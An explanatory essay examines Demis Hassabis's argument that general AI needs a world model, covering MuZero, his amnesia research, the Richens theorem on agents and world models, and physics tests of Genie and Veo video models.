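# Demis Hassabis on world models, Project Astra and the universal AI assistant

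## What a world model is and why Hassabis wants one

Demis Hassabis is a British AI researcher who co-founded DeepMind in 2010, after careers in video games and neuroscience. He shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry for AlphaFold, a program that predicts the shapes of proteins. He believes artificial general intelligence (AGI) will need a world model, a learned ability to predict how the physical world behaves and how actions change it. Google DeepMind, the Google division that grew out of his company, makes an interactive simulator called Genie and a video generator called Veo, and he presents both as steps towards such a model. He wants to use it in robots and in a universal assistant that accompanies people on their phones or glasses.

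Hassabis was chief executive of Google DeepMind until 5 August 2026, when he became its chair and the chief scientist of Alphabet, Google's parent company. In *The next chapter of our AI momentum*, Hassabis and Sundar Pichai, Google's chief executive, told staff that Hassabis was giving up daily operations to concentrate on the larger questions around AGI. He still leads Isomorphic Labs, Alphabet's drug-discovery company. Koray Kavukcuoglu, previously the lab's chief technology officer, now oversees its models and frontier research. He reports to Pichai, and Hassabis advises him. Nolan (2026) noted in *Demis Hassabis steps down from Google DeepMind CEO role* that, at the time, the next flagship model was months late and several senior researchers had left for competitors.

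In Hassabis and Manyika (2026), *AI as the Ultimate Tool for Science*, Hassabis defines AGI as a system with all the cognitive capabilities of the human mind. He uses the brain as the yardstick because it is the only proof so far that general intelligence is possible. One test he proposes is to train a system on nothing later than 1910 and see whether it arrives at general relativity, as Einstein did in 1915. He also expects consistency, so a system that solves olympiad problems but fails at elementary mathematics when someone rewords the question would not qualify. Kantrowitz (2026), in *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis on AI's Next Breakthroughs*, asked him that January whether the field had already passed AGI. He said no, added physical intelligence of the kind athletes have to the requirements, and put AGI five to ten years away. In a Stanford talk that McDowell (2026) published in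 June, he estimated 2030, give or take a year.

Part of the need for a world model follows from the physical requirement in Hassabis's definition of AGI. A machine that has to return a tennis serve, for example, must anticipate where the ball will go. Someone who uses "AGI" for a system that can do any job at a computer needs another argument for why it requires a world model.

### World model, world simulator, intuitive physics

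In reinforcement learning, the branch of AI that trains agents by reward, a world model is a prediction of the next state from the present state and an action:

p(next state | state, action)

The vertical bar means "given". A state describes the situation in whatever detail matters for what happens next. For each state and action, the model assigns probabilities that sum to 1 across the states that could follow. Feeding a predicted state back in with another action gives a prediction two steps ahead, and repeating this gives one three steps ahead. Google DeepMind's wording is close to the formula. In *Project Genie*, Rivas, Breece and Chambers (2026) describe a world model as something that simulates an environment's dynamics, predicting how they evolve and how actions affect them.

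Hassabis uses the term more loosely. In a December 2025 podcast with the mathematician Hannah Fry, which Versolexis transcribed, he described a model that understands cause and effect in the mechanics of the world, and mentioned intuitive physics, robots, Genie and Veo alongside it. It helps to distinguish some of these.

An *internal world model* is predictive knowledge inside an agent or a language model. Nobody can observe it directly. If a robot's network predicts that a full glass will spill, an observer can only infer this from what the robot does or from experiments on the network. A *world simulator* is a separate system that outputs a world for people or agents to act in. In Genie, for example, the scene changes when the user presses a key, and anyone can see and judge the result. Veo generates video but does not respond to a user's actions frame by frame, so it lacks the formula's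 action term.

*Intuitive physics* means having expectations about things like liquids, gravity and collisions without using equations. In the Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for Demis Hassabis*, Hassabis compared it to a child's understanding as opposed to a PhD student's. It covers only part of what a world model might have to predict, since the world also contains door locks, traffic rules and other people. An agent benefits from a successful simulator only if it learns from the simulated world or consults it while deciding what to do.

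### Moving a full glass

Hassabis gave Fridman the example that a glass pushed off a table may shatter and spill its contents. A slightly longer version, with invented numbers, shows how such a prediction is useful.

A robot has to move a full glass across a table. Success is worth 10 and a spill is worth −50. The robot can push the glass, which spills it 30% of the time, or lift it, which spills it 5% of the time but costs 1 in extra time. The robot runs both actions through its model and weights each outcome by its probability:

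| Action | Calculation | Expected value |
|---|---|---|
| Push | 0.70 × 10 + 0.30 × (−50) | −8 |
| Lift | 0.95 × 10 + 0.05 × (−50) − 1 | 6 |

An agent with a world model can learn to lift a glass without spilling anything, because it simulates the results of its actions before it acts. The alternative is model-free learning, in which the agent estimates directly from experience which actions lead to good results, and would spill many glasses along the way.

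The world model supplies only the spill probabilities. Whoever decides what the robot is for chooses the 10 and the −50.

Now suppose the model wrongly puts the risk of a spill from pushing at 2%. Pushing then appears to be worth 0.98 × 10 + 0.02 × (−50) = 8.8, more than the 6 for lifting, so the robot pushes, even though the real average is still −8. If q is the estimated chance of a spill, pushing appears to be worth 10 − 60q, so it looks better than lifting only when the estimate is below about 6.7%. A robot that put the risk at 20% would be wrong by a third but would still lift the glass. An error's importance therefore depends on whether it changes the decision, which a general score for realism does not measure.

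Longer plans need more accurate predictions. If a plan has ten steps and the model predicts each one correctly 95% of the time, independently of the others, the whole forecast is right only about 60% of the time. *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model* (Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues, 2019), which Hassabis co-wrote, warns that modelling errors may compound during planning. Yet long plans are a large part of why he wants world models. He gave Kantrowitz the example of a person who spends four years on a degree to have a better job in ten years. He also wants robots to imagine many possible courses of action before they choose one.

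### From Theme Park to MuZero

Hassabis wrote in a post that building world models "has always been the plan" for reaching AGI, according to The Decoder's *Google Deepmind CEO Demis Hassabis says world models are making progress*. He dated the idea to his teens. There is a record to compare with this claim, which is useful because people tend to see their own past as more consistent than it was.

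It starts with Theme Park, a game in which the player runs an amusement park. Hassabis worked on its AI at 17. He told Fridman that the designers of his games set the parameters and starting conditions, and the simulation then adapted to what the player did, so no two people had the same game. Theme Park was therefore a world simulator in the sense above, except that nothing in it was learned, so programmers had to write the rules by which one state led to the next. Hassabis also wrote physics engines in those years and remembers the work as painstaking, which is why he is impressed that a video model can learn from footage how liquids behave.

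He then did a doctorate in cognitive neuroscience, studying memory and imagination. Doctors had already noticed that people with severe amnesia seemed to have trouble imagining the future as well as remembering the past. When the amnesic patient known as HM was asked in 1992 what he would do the next day, he answered "whatever is beneficial", according to the 2014 review *Memory, Imagination, and Predicting the Future*. Such observations were anecdotal, or came from patients whose brain damage was too widespread to link the problem to one region.

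In *Patients with hippocampal amnesia cannot imagine new experiences*, Hassabis, Kumaran and colleagues (2007) tested whether people with this form of amnesia could imagine new experiences. They recruited five men with amnesia whose damage appeared confined to the hippocampus, a structure deep in the brain that memory depends on, and ten healthy men, two matched to each patient by age, education and IQ. Each participant heard ten cues. Seven described ordinary settings, such as lying on a white sandy beach in a tropical bay, and three concerned the participant's own possible future, such as the coming weekend. Participants had to imagine being in each scene and describe it in as much detail as possible, without recounting a memory. A card on the desk showed the cue so that nobody would fail merely by forgetting it.

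On an index of overall richness from 0 to 60, the patients averaged 27.54 and the controls 45.06 (P = 0.002). The gap was proportionally wider on spatial coherence, a measure of whether the scene held together as one place, based on which statements participants chose as true of what they had imagined. Patients averaged 0.10 and controls 3.68 (P = 0.007). The patients tended to report separate images rather than a whole scene. Missing knowledge does not seem to explain the difference, since one patient did no better when the researchers gave him photographs, sounds and smells. Yet the patients rated their sense of being in the scene about as high as the controls did.

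The study is small and has other weaknesses. The main scorer knew who was a patient, and a second scorer, who did not, checked the descriptions of only two participants. One patient, P01, performed normally. Excluding him and his two controls did not change which results were significant, and the researchers suspected that he had some working hippocampal tissue left. Maguire, Vargha-Khadem and Hassabis (2010), in *Imagining fictitious and future experiences*, followed this up with a similar patient, Jon, who has had amnesia since early in life. Both men had lost half the volume of each hippocampus, and both showed activity in what remained. *Patient HC with developmental amnesia can construct future scenarios* (2011) reports another exception. It also cites contrary findings in other amnesic patients, and a rival theory that people imagine the future by recombining details of past experiences,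 with no special role for building a coherent scene.

In 凤凰网's *“现代AI九成突破都来自我们！”面对核心团队被挖，谷歌DeepMind掌门人的回应挺硬* (2026), a Chinese version of an interview he gave in Cannes, Hassabis connects the 2007 study with AI and with the idea that human imagination is a physics simulator. The experiment only partly supports that idea. Participants described scenes but were not asked what would happen if they pushed something over, so the study did not measure prediction of the next state from an action. The patients also had normal language and an average verbal IQ of 103, so much of what people ordinarily call intelligence had survived the loss. The finding suggests ideas for AI, but it cannot show that a general intelligence must have a simulator inside it.

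At DeepMind, Hassabis returned to games, this time as test beds. Games have clear goals, and an agent can practise in them as often as needed. The lab's first major success, a system that learned to play Atari games from screen pixels, was model-free, meaning it learned which actions earned rewards without predicting the next frame. Its lack of a world model is in some tension with the word "always".

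AlphaGo, which beat the champion Lee Sedol at the board game Go in 2016, planned ahead. Go has about 10^170 possible positions, far too many to search, so AlphaGo learned which moves were plausible and examined only those. Hassabis calls this a model of the game. By the formula above, however, AlphaGo learned a guide to good moves. Its programmers supplied the rules of Go, which always give the correct next position.

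MuZero, the system that Schrittwieser and colleagues presented in 2019, had to do without them. It works in a loop:

1. A representation function turns the board or screen into a hidden state, a list of numbers.
2. A dynamics function takes that hidden state and a possible action, and outputs a new hidden state and the expected immediate reward.
3. A prediction function reads from each hidden state which moves look promising and how well things are likely to turn out.
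4. A tree search repeats the second and third steps along many imagined lines of play, spending most of its effort on the promising ones, and then picks a real move.

Training adjusts all three functions together so that their predictions match the actual rewards, the moves selected by search and the final results. MuZero's predecessor, AlphaZero, had been given the rules of each game. MuZero matched it at chess and shogi, and slightly surpassed it at Go, without being given the rules. Across 57 Atari games, MuZero's median score was 2,041% of a human tester's. The best earlier system, the model-free R2D2, had a median of 1,921%, and MuZero beat it in 42 of the 57 games.

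Those results are good evidence that an agent can learn a model accurate enough to plan with, but weaker evidence that planning is why it wins. More time to plan kept improving MuZero's play in Go. In Atari it helped only a little, and the gains levelled off at about 100 simulated lines, which the researchers suggest may be because the model was less accurate there. When they replaced MuZero's training objective with a model-free one and removed the search, the agent learned Ms. Pac-Man more slowly and ended with a much lower score. But that test changed several things at once, so it does not show how much the model itself contributed.

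MuZero's model is also an unusual world model because its hidden state does not have to resemble the board or hold enough information to reconstruct it. The state only has to keep what bears on rewards, moves and results. The model is strictly internal and produces no images, whereas Genie has to generate every leaf and shadow, whether or not they matter to a decision. MuZero's dynamics function also predicts a single next state, rather than a range of possible states with probabilities. The researchers left chance events to later work, but a robot carrying a full glass would have to account for them.

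The record partly supports Hassabis. His games and his doctorate both involved simulation, and by 2019 at the latest the lab was publishing work on agents that planned with models they had learned themselves. The MuZero paper gives a familiar reason for the effort: dependence on known rules had kept planning methods out of robotics, industrial control and "intelligent assistants". However, MuZero learned each game separately and had a score to learn from, which everyday life does not provide. It is also unclear whether a model of everyday life has to be learned from anything beyond the enormous amount that people have already written.

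## The argument that general intelligence needs a model of the physical world

Hassabis makes his case for world models in interviews, a piece at a time. Three of them, with Hannah Fry in December 2025, CNBC in January 2026 and the news site Semafor in June 2026, contain between them an argument with four premises:

1. An AGI must match the full range of human cognition.
2. That range includes predicting physical causes and effects.
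3. Text carries too little information about them.
4. Video and interaction can supply what text lacks.

The first premise is Hassabis's definition of AGI. He repeated it at the World Economic Forum in Davos in January 2026, adding "and I mean all" (Kahn, 2026, *AI luminaries at Davos clash over how close human-level intelligence really is*).

He stated the second one most directly in an interview with Semafor on a stage in Cannes. Reed Albergotti asked him whether the path to AGI ran through text-based models such as Anthropic's Mythos, which might soon improve themselves, or still required a multimodal approach, one that also handles images, sound and video. In the transcript, *DeepMind Chief Demis Hassabis Says Google's Still Winning AI Talent* (2026), Hassabis answers that his lab bets on several approaches, but that a "full AGI system" will eventually have to understand the physical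 world as well. Albergotti said he would take that as a no. Hassabis gave the examples of robots and an assistant on smart glasses. Both need physical understanding because of the job they do, so they don't show that a system for, say, designing drugs would need it too, and his claim depends mostly on what counts as a "full" system.

Hassabis concedes a good deal on the third premise. According to Versolexis's transcript, he told Fry that language models understand more than he and his colleagues expected, because language contains more about the world than "maybe even linguists imagined". He thinks language still leaves out much of how things move and fit together in space. Some information about the world is hard to put into words, such as a smell or the angles of a robot's motors, and some is missing because people don't bother to write it down.

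The CNBC interview covers the fourth in the most detail. According to a summary, Stellar Moments' *Demis Hassabis* (2026), he explained that a model such as Veo learns from millions of hours of video that objects fall, liquids flow and light behaves consistently. He did not think this was enough for a useful world model, which would have to predict physical interactions well enough for robotics, and fast enough to run while a robot is deciding what to do. Models would learn about interaction partly from simulators, since an agent can practise inside worlds that Genie generates. The argument depends on video models eventually learning a lot of physics, and how much they have learned so far is an empirical question.

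Hassabis still sees a role for language models. He told Fry that Google DeepMind would have to combine its projects into "one big model", which might then be a candidate for what he called proto-AGI. In its description of The Tech Download's *How DeepMind Plans to Reach AGI Safely* (2026), CNBC also presents world models as converging with today's language models. At Cannes, Hassabis said he expected Veo and Omni, another of the lab's media generators, to feed into its foundation models, large general-purpose models such as Gemini. In a Bloomberg interview at Davos, according to Stellar Moments' *Hassabis on an AI Shift Bigger Than the Industrial Age* (2026), he called it "clearly wrong" that transformers, the type of network behind today's language models, were a dead end.

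Google's robotics models already combine language and physical action to some extent. In a September 2025 interview transcribed by The Singju Post (2025), Hassabis described them as Gemini with extra training on robot data. A person can tell a robot to put the yellow object into the red bucket, and the model turns the sentence into movements.

### Amodei and LeCun at Davos

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, shared a stage with Hassabis at Davos. According to Kahn, Amodei predicted that AI models would replace the work of all software developers within a year and reach "Nobel-level" research in several fields within two, and that half of white-collar jobs would disappear within five. That same week, Hassabis said that current systems were "nowhere near" AGI and gave AGI a 50% chance of arriving within the decade.

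Both forecasts could come true, although they seem to conflict. A system could do every software developer's job and still fail Hassabis's definition because it cannot carry a glass of water. The problem with the first premise is that a definition of AGI can't be used to predict when AI will start to change the world. AI that automated most research would matter enormously even if it never touched an object, and it might also design robots that could handle physical tasks.

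Hassabis has another argument that does not depend on the definition. He thinks scientists make discoveries partly by running simulations in their heads. According to Cát Tiên's summary of the CNBC interview in *Google CEO DeepMind points out major vulnerabilities of modern AI models*, he said that AI systems cannot yet create and run internal simulations to test hypotheses, as excellent scientists do. At Cannes he said, "Imagination is a type of simulation". Albergotti (2026), in *the link between AI for art and AI for science*, connects this remark with Einstein imagining himself on a train travelling near the speed of light. If original science depends on this kind of imagination, even an AI without a body would need a model of the physical world.

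The argument is plausible for some of physics, but it is harder to see why it would hold for all science. Hassabis's own AlphaFold is a possible counterexample, since it predicts the shapes of proteins without having been taught how liquids pour. He could reply that AlphaFold answered a question people had set and did not think up a new one.

Yann LeCun, who won the Turing Award for his work on neural networks, spoke separately at Davos. He had left Meta in November 2025 to found Advanced Machine Intelligence Labs, a company that aims to learn world models from video. He holds that large language models will never reach humanlike intelligence, and that they have done so well because "language is easy". He said that AI can pass the bar exam and write code, but there are still no domestic robots and no cars that can drive themselves everywhere. He also said he could not imagine building agents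 that can't predict the consequences of their actions.

LeCun therefore accepts the second and third premises in a stronger form than Hassabis does, but he wants a different kind of system, whereas Hassabis wants a merger. LeCun rejects the first premise. According to Cát Tiên, he argues that general intelligence does not exist, because human intelligence is highly specialised, and Hassabis replied that LeCun was confusing general intelligence with universal intelligence. Hassabis has a point, since a brain can be flexible across many fields without being good at everything. But if LeCun is even partly right, a list of all human abilities is a list of one species' specialities, and a machine that lacked one of them might still be as general as a human.

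### What text leaves out

When Hassabis says that language leaves out much of the physical world, he does not distinguish between what cannot be put into words and what nobody has written down. What nobody has written down is less of an obstacle than it seems, because a reader can infer much that a text does not state.

A glass 6 cm across, filled to 1 cm below the rim, starts to spill when tilted about 18 degrees. Few people have ever written this down, but it follows from school geometry, because the water's surface stays level and reaches the rim when the tangent of the angle is 1/3. A language model that has learned the geometry can calculate the angle without having seen a glass. A robot carrying the glass also has to see how full it is and correct its grip in a fraction of a second as the water sloshes. Those skills are hard to learn from text, so the third premise is more convincing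 about perception and movement than about knowledge of physics.

Language models may already have internal world models. *General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) cites an experiment by Li and colleagues (2022), who trained a network to predict moves in the board game Othello. The network saw only lists of moves, yet the researchers could read the position of the pieces from its internal activity. When they altered that activity, its predictions changed as if the pieces had moved. Richens and colleagues do not count this as a world model, because it represents the present state without predicting how an action will change it.

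*Qwen-AgentWorld* (2026) describes a language model that researchers trained to predict how the text-based environments in which AI agents work will respond to an action. The researchers tried using this model as a simulator separate from the agent, and also using one model as both simulator and agent, which resembles the merger Hassabis has in mind. The work shows that a language model can be a world model, with states, actions and predictions but no pictures. It does not refute the third premise, because the environments the model predicts are made of language.

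Almost everyone can agree that AGI needs a world model if the term is defined loosely enough. *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) notes that researchers use the term for learned simulators, video generators, predictors of an environment's dynamics, and models that predict observations and actions together. The leading labs also don't have to choose between text and other kinds of data. Hassabis, for example, said in 2025 that his lab had wanted Gemini to be multimodal from the beginning. The remaining disagreement is over how much an AI has to learn from video and action, and whether it helps to build a system that generates whole worlds.

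### What the Richens theorem proves

Richens and colleagues, all at Google DeepMind, proved that, under certain assumptions, an agent cannot become general without learning a world model.

The environment has a finite number of states, its probabilities stay the same over time, and some sequence of actions leads from any state to any other. The agent sees the whole state and never acts at random. People can give it goals made up of several sub-goals in order, with alternatives allowed. In one of the paper's examples, a robot has to clean the kitchen and the living room, in either order, and then return to its charger. A goal's depth, n, is the number of sub-goals in its longest sequence.

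The agent must also be competent, meaning that for every goal up to depth n, its chance of success is at least 1 − δ times that of the best possible agent, where δ is a failure rate between 0 and 1. It does not matter how the agent was built or trained.

The proof works by recovering the environment's probabilities from the agent's choices. Suppose an outsider wants to know how often pushing a full glass spills it. The true figure is 30%, as in the earlier example, but the outsider can only set goals and watch what the agent does.

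1. The outsider asks for ten pushes, with the agent refilling the glass and putting it back each time. The agent succeeds if it gets at most r spills, or if it gets more than r, but its first action commits it to one of the two.
2. With r = 2, the chance of at most two spills is 38% and the chance of more than two is 62%. A good agent bets on more than two.
3. With r = 3, the chance of at most three spills is 65%, so the agent now bets on at most three.
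4. The switch comes at the median number of spills. Here that is three in ten, so the outsider estimates the risk at 30%.
5. Doing the same for every state, action and outcome gives the whole table of p(next state | state, action), which is a world model.

The agent never outputs a probability, but the outsider has rebuilt the table from the agent's choices alone, so whatever produces those choices must contain the information.

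An agent that sometimes fails may switch too early or too late, which makes the estimate less accurate. If P is the true probability, the error is at most

√[2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ))]

For a 30% risk and a failure rate of 0.1, the bound is about 7 percentage points at depth 100 and 0.7 points at depth 10,000. Agents that can handle longer goals must therefore have better models. But for a 1% risk, the bound at depth 100 is about 1.5 points, more than the risk itself, so a capable agent may know almost nothing about unlikely accidents.

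Depth also matters because, as a second theorem in the paper shows, an agent whose goals all end with its next action does not need a world model. It only has to know that lifting the glass is safer than pushing it, and that ranking does not reveal how likely either action is to go wrong.

Richens and colleagues also tested the method on agents in a small random environment with 20 states and 5 actions. Every agent failed completely at some goals, which violates the assumption of competence. The method still recovered the probabilities with a low average error, and the error shrank as the agents learned to handle deeper goals. This suggests that the result can still hold when an agent is imperfect, though the test environment was far simpler than the physical world.

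The other assumptions are less realistic. A real kitchen has states that an agent cannot leave, because no sequence of actions makes a shattered glass whole again. A robot also never sees the whole state of a room. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) addresses that last problem and extends the proof to agents that act partly at random, provided their failure rate is below one half.

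Cifuentes also found that simpler goals are enough. If each push has a 30% risk of a spill, an ideal agent choosing between a spill in one push and three clean pushes in a row picks the clean pushes, which have a 34% chance (0.7³). It picks the spill over four clean pushes in a row, which have a 24% chance. From those two choices alone, an observer can infer that the risk is between about 28% and 32%.

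The extension to partly hidden worlds is weaker than it sounds. The goals still refer to the true state, so the agent can achieve one without knowing that it has. Because nothing penalises delay, the agent can do as well as possible on the goals in the proof by moving at random after its first choice. Cifuentes points out that a time penalty might make the result false. If the goals referred only to what the agent could observe, an ideal agent might not need to know the true probabilities.

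The theorem is good support for part of Hassabis's case. If assumptions like the theorem's hold, an agent that reliably carries out long plans in the physical world must have learned how that world responds to its actions. But this model is implicit in the agent's behaviour. It does not have to produce images or exist as a separate program like Genie, and Richens and colleagues state that they have not shown that the agent uses it to plan. The theorem also applies only to the environment in which the agent is competent, so a general agent for office software would need a model of that software but not of the physical world.

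Richens and colleagues take their result as a reason to build explicit world models, since learning one is unavoidable. It could equally be a reason to train an agent on a wide range of long tasks and let the model form by itself. The choice depends on which approach needs fewer resources and is more reliable.

It also complicates LeCun's case. If he is right that agents must predict the consequences of their actions, then a language model that works well as an agent is evidence that it can make such predictions, at least about the software it operates. In May, Hassabis told Axios that agents were "really happening now" (*DeepMind CEO*, 2026).

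### The missing abilities and the mathematics of 2026

In January 2026 Hassabis told CNBC that AI still could not do long-term planning, continual learning or deeper reasoning, and that it struggled to invent anything really new. At Davos that month he added long-term memory and learning from a few examples to the list. He also said that AI would have to come up with its own breakthrough conjectures, which he considered much harder than proving other people's.

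AI results in mathematics tested parts of this list sooner than he may have expected. In October, OpenAI announced in *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding* that its models had proved the local smoothing conjecture, a 1991 problem about how sharply waves can focus. In early December, the user djbinder published *Quantifying the mathocalypse* on the forum LessWrong, counting 32 of the 100 most-discussed open problems in mathematics as resolved in the previous six months, during a wave of AI results. That was more than were resolved between 1992 and 2025.

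AI proofs of famous conjectures weaken Hassabis's complaint about reasoning more than his other complaints. He could still object that a system that can prove them should not make silly mistakes elsewhere, but that objection is about consistency and no longer shows that AI cannot reason deeply.

Success in mathematics makes it more likely that AI can plan for the long term outside mathematics, but does not prove it. A long proof needs a strategy and many intermediate steps, and AI has now managed some very long ones. However, a mathematician who makes a mistake loses only time, and a computer can check whether each step is valid. Someone who spends four years on a degree gets slower and vaguer feedback and cannot start again.

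Hassabis said in September 2025 that AI could perhaps prove a conjecture that someone gave it but could not think of a new one. Most of the problems on djbinder's list fit this distinction, because people had posed them. A result on matrix multiplication is harder to fit. The school method for multiplying two n-by-n matrices takes about n³ operations. Decades of work had lowered the exponent from 3 to about 2.37, and many researchers expected it to reach 2 eventually. In November, as Maier (2026) recounts in *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2*, OpenAI released an AI-generated proof that the exponent is exactly 9/4. People had asked the question, but the AI had to find an answer that many of them did not expect, which weakens the claim that AI cannot form a new hypothesis. The result does not meet Hassabis's Einstein test, because the test requires a new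 theory of the physical world and the proof answers a well-defined question.

A model of the physical world does not solve the problem of continual learning. Hassabis complains that an AI model stops learning when its developers finish training it, whereas a person keeps learning from each day's work. He told Kantrowitz, in *Inside Google DeepMind's AI Strategy*, that nobody had solved this problem yet. In a talk in April 2026 he still named continual learning, memory and reasoning as gaps, but that October he told *The Wall Street Journal Magazine* that AGI could arrive in 2028 or 2029, according to 24matins' *Demis Hassabis prévoit l'arrivée de l'AGI dès 2028* (2026).

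The proofs are not evidence for or against the claim that AI can predict physical events, since a system can settle a conjecture about waves without being able to catch a ball. But they make the first premise more important, because an AI can now do some of the most admired intellectual work and, by Hassabis's definition, would still fall short of AGI if it could not judge what will happen to a glass at the edge of a table.

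## What Genie and Veo show about machine understanding of physics

Gameplay footage shows what happened on the screen but rarely which buttons the player pressed. A world model needs both because it predicts what follows from an action. *Genie* (Bruce, Dennis and colleagues, 2024) describes a way to infer the missing actions from the footage.

They began with more than 200,000 hours of public internet videos of 2D platform games, in which a character runs and jumps across a landscape seen from the side. Filtering left 30,000 hours of 16-second clips, at ten frames a second and only 160 × 90 pixels. The system works as follows:

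1. A tokenizer compresses the video into tokens, whole numbers that each stand for one of 1,024 learned visual patterns.
2. An action network looks at the frames so far and at the next frame, and picks one of eight codes to describe the change. Another network sees only the earlier frames and the code, and has to reconstruct the next frame from them.
3. A dynamics model takes the tokens of the past frames and the code, and predicts the tokens of the next frame.
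4. When someone plays, that person's choice replaces the action network. The player supplies a starting image and picks a number from 0 to 7, the dynamics model predicts the next frame, and the loop repeats.

Eight codes carry only three bits of information per frame, far too little to describe a picture. Training therefore pushes the codes to represent whatever changes the scene most and cannot be predicted from earlier frames, which in a platform game is usually the player's move. No code is labelled "jump", so players have to learn what each one does by trying it, but a code keeps its meaning from one scene to another.

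The dynamics model has 10.1 billion of the system's 10.7 billion parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. Bruce and colleagues also trained a smaller version on robot videos, again without action labels, and it learned how a bag of crisps deforms.

### From Genie 2 to Genie 4

Genie 2 made the worlds three-dimensional. In *Genie 2*, Parker-Holder, Ball and colleagues (2024), a team that included Hassabis, turned a single image into a scene that a person could explore with a keyboard and mouse. The model could correctly redraw parts of the scene that had been out of view. Worlds lasted up to a minute, though most published examples ran for 10 to 20 seconds, and only a lower-quality version worked in real time. In one outtake, a ghost appears in a garden while the player does nothing. According to Engadget's *Google DeepMind's Genie 3 can dynamically alter the state*, the picture was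 360p and the model often began to hallucinate well before the minute was up.

Genie 3, announced in August 2025, runs in real time at 720p and 24 frames a second (Parker-Holder and Fruchter, 2025, *Genie 3*). Its worlds stay largely consistent for several minutes, and its visual memory reaches back about one minute, so trees beside a building are still there when the player turns back. The system generates each frame from the earlier frames and the user's actions, without a 3D map, and small errors can accumulate. Users can also type in events, such as a change of weather or a new character.

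Genie 4 followed in October 2026. Google DeepMind's *Genie 4* describes worlds with sound, including characters' speech, and text commands that also move the camera while the world is running. Gangwar (2026), in *Google's Genie 4 lets you build worlds*, explains that a Gemini model breaks a complicated request into steps, watches the scene as Genie generates it, and revises the steps if the user intervenes.

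Sources give different figures for how long a Genie 4 world lasts. Google DeepMind lists "around a minute of continuous interaction" among the model's limitations, which is a limit on session length. Gangwar says a scene stays consistent for up to two minutes, "double Genie 3's limit". That may refer to visual memory, which lasted one minute in Genie 3, but a player could not use two minutes of memory in a one-minute session. Neither figure is evidence that Genie 4 runs longer than Genie 3, which supported a few minutes.

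### What Hassabis infers from Veo 3

On his podcast in July 2025, Lex Fridman asked Hassabis how well Veo 3, released two months earlier, understood the world. Hassabis answered that predicting the next frames coherently "is a form of understanding", though not a deep philosophical one. He argued that a system must have modelled a good deal of how things move to produce eight seconds of video that are hard to fault at a glance.

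He also thought Veo 3 challenged the neuroscience theory of action in perception, according to which a creature has to act in the world to perceive it deeply. Five or ten years earlier, he would have expected an AI to need a robot body, or at least simulated actions, to learn intuitive physics. He was surprised that watching now seemed to be enough.

Google has since built on this idea with Gemini Omni, a media generator released in May 2026. Google DeepMind says Omni anchors Genie 4's worlds in "real-world appearance and behavior". Using Omni this way makes sense only if it has learned something about how objects behave as well as how they look.

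A system could not draw water pouring from so many jugs and angles without some information about how water moves. But a clip that looks plausible to a viewer at a glance can still mislead an agent, which needs to know what will happen if it acts.

Suppose that 20% of street clips show an open umbrella, and that it is raining in 90% of those and in 10% of the others. A model that sees only an umbrella should put the chance of rain at 90%. Now suppose a user opens umbrellas at random moments, whatever the weather. The chance of rain is then the overall rate, 0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.1 = 26%, because umbrellas do not cause rain. Statisticians write the two quantities differently:

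p(rain | umbrella) = 0.90

p(rain | do(umbrella)) = 0.26

A simulator that darkens the sky when the user opens an umbrella has mistaken a correlation in its footage for cause and effect. Veo can rely on such correlations because nobody intervenes in its clips, but Genie has to predict what a user's action would cause. Genie's hidden actions do not remove the problem, because each action code represents a change between frames, whatever caused it. If umbrellas always opened in the same frame as the rain began, a single code could come to represent both.

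Motamed, Culp and colleagues (2025), in *Do generative video models understand physical principles?*, set out the sceptics' argument that a model which only watches would find it "nearly impossible" to tell correlation from causation. That seems too strong. A model could learn that umbrellas don't cause rain from footage of the first drops falling before umbrellas open, and of people opening umbrellas in shops and on sunny beaches. Every clip of a child pushing a cup off a table also records an experiment, even if the model did not choose it. But a passive learner cannot run the experiment that would settle a question the footage leaves open.

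### Testing the physics

Motamed and colleagues, working at Google DeepMind, built a test called Physics-IQ. They filmed 66 small events, such as a row of falling dominoes interrupted by a rubber duck in the middle. Filming each event twice from three camera angles gave 396 videos of eight seconds each. A model receives the first three seconds, or only the last frame of those three seconds, and generates the next five. Software then compares where, when and how much things move in the generated and real videos, and how far the pixels differ. Real dominoes don't fall in exactly the same way twice, so a score of 100 means that the generated video is as close to the real one as a second real take would be.

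VideoPoet did best of the eight models, with 29.5. OpenAI's Sora came last with 10.0, although its videos looked the most real. When Gemini 1.5 Pro had to pick the fake from a pair, it was right only 55.6% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. In one Runway Gen 3 clip, someone lowers a burning match into water, a candle appears from nowhere, and the match lights it. The researchers found no significant correlation between realism and physics. With eight models, the comparison could detect only a strong correlation, and Sora lost points partly for cutting to new camera angles. Still, the result is a good reason not to judge a model's physics by how real its videos look.

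*Physics-IQ Verified* (Rädsch, Asano and colleagues, 2026) corrected 57.6% of the original test's samples. Some descriptions were false or left out information even a person would need to predict the outcome, and some reference videos contained movement unrelated to the experiment. After the corrections and a change in scoring, Wan 2.2 fell from first to third among six models, and P-Video fell from fourth to last. A low score on the original test may therefore reflect unclear instructions as well as bad physics.

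Physics-IQ's first results covered models from before Veo 2 was generally available. Wiedemer, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Video models are zero-shot learners and reasoners*, tested Veo itself, using only prompts to give it tasks it had not been specially trained for. They compared eight-second clips from Veo 3 and Veo 2, which Google had released about half a year apart, to show how fast the models were improving. A language model rewrites the prompt before Veo receives it. The researchers treated the rewriter and the generator as one system and acknowledged that the language model probably solved some of the tasks. Treating them as one system is reasonable for judging a product, but it makes the results weaker evidence about what Veo learned from video.

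In *PhyRubric*, Chen, Kang and colleagues (2026) tested Veo 3.1 and nine other models that November. They wrote 245 captions for everyday events, such as a lamp lighting up when someone turns its switch, and gave each one a checklist of what the video had to show and what would count as a violation. Veo 3.1's videos were both faithful to the caption and physically plausible 36.2% of the time, compared with 44.2% for the top model, ByteDance's Seedance 2.5. Veo scored 48% on optics but 15% on the visible effects of sound, such as water rippling beside a loudspeaker. Some of these failures are weak evidence about the models' understanding of physics, since models often did not show the event at all. The captions also stated the outcome, so Veo did not have to predict it.

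Predicting the outcome matters more for an agent. The abstract of NeurIPS's *Keynote #9 Genie 3* presents typed events as a way to model counterfactuals, or what would have happened under other conditions. Such scenes are useful for training only if the change has the right consequences.

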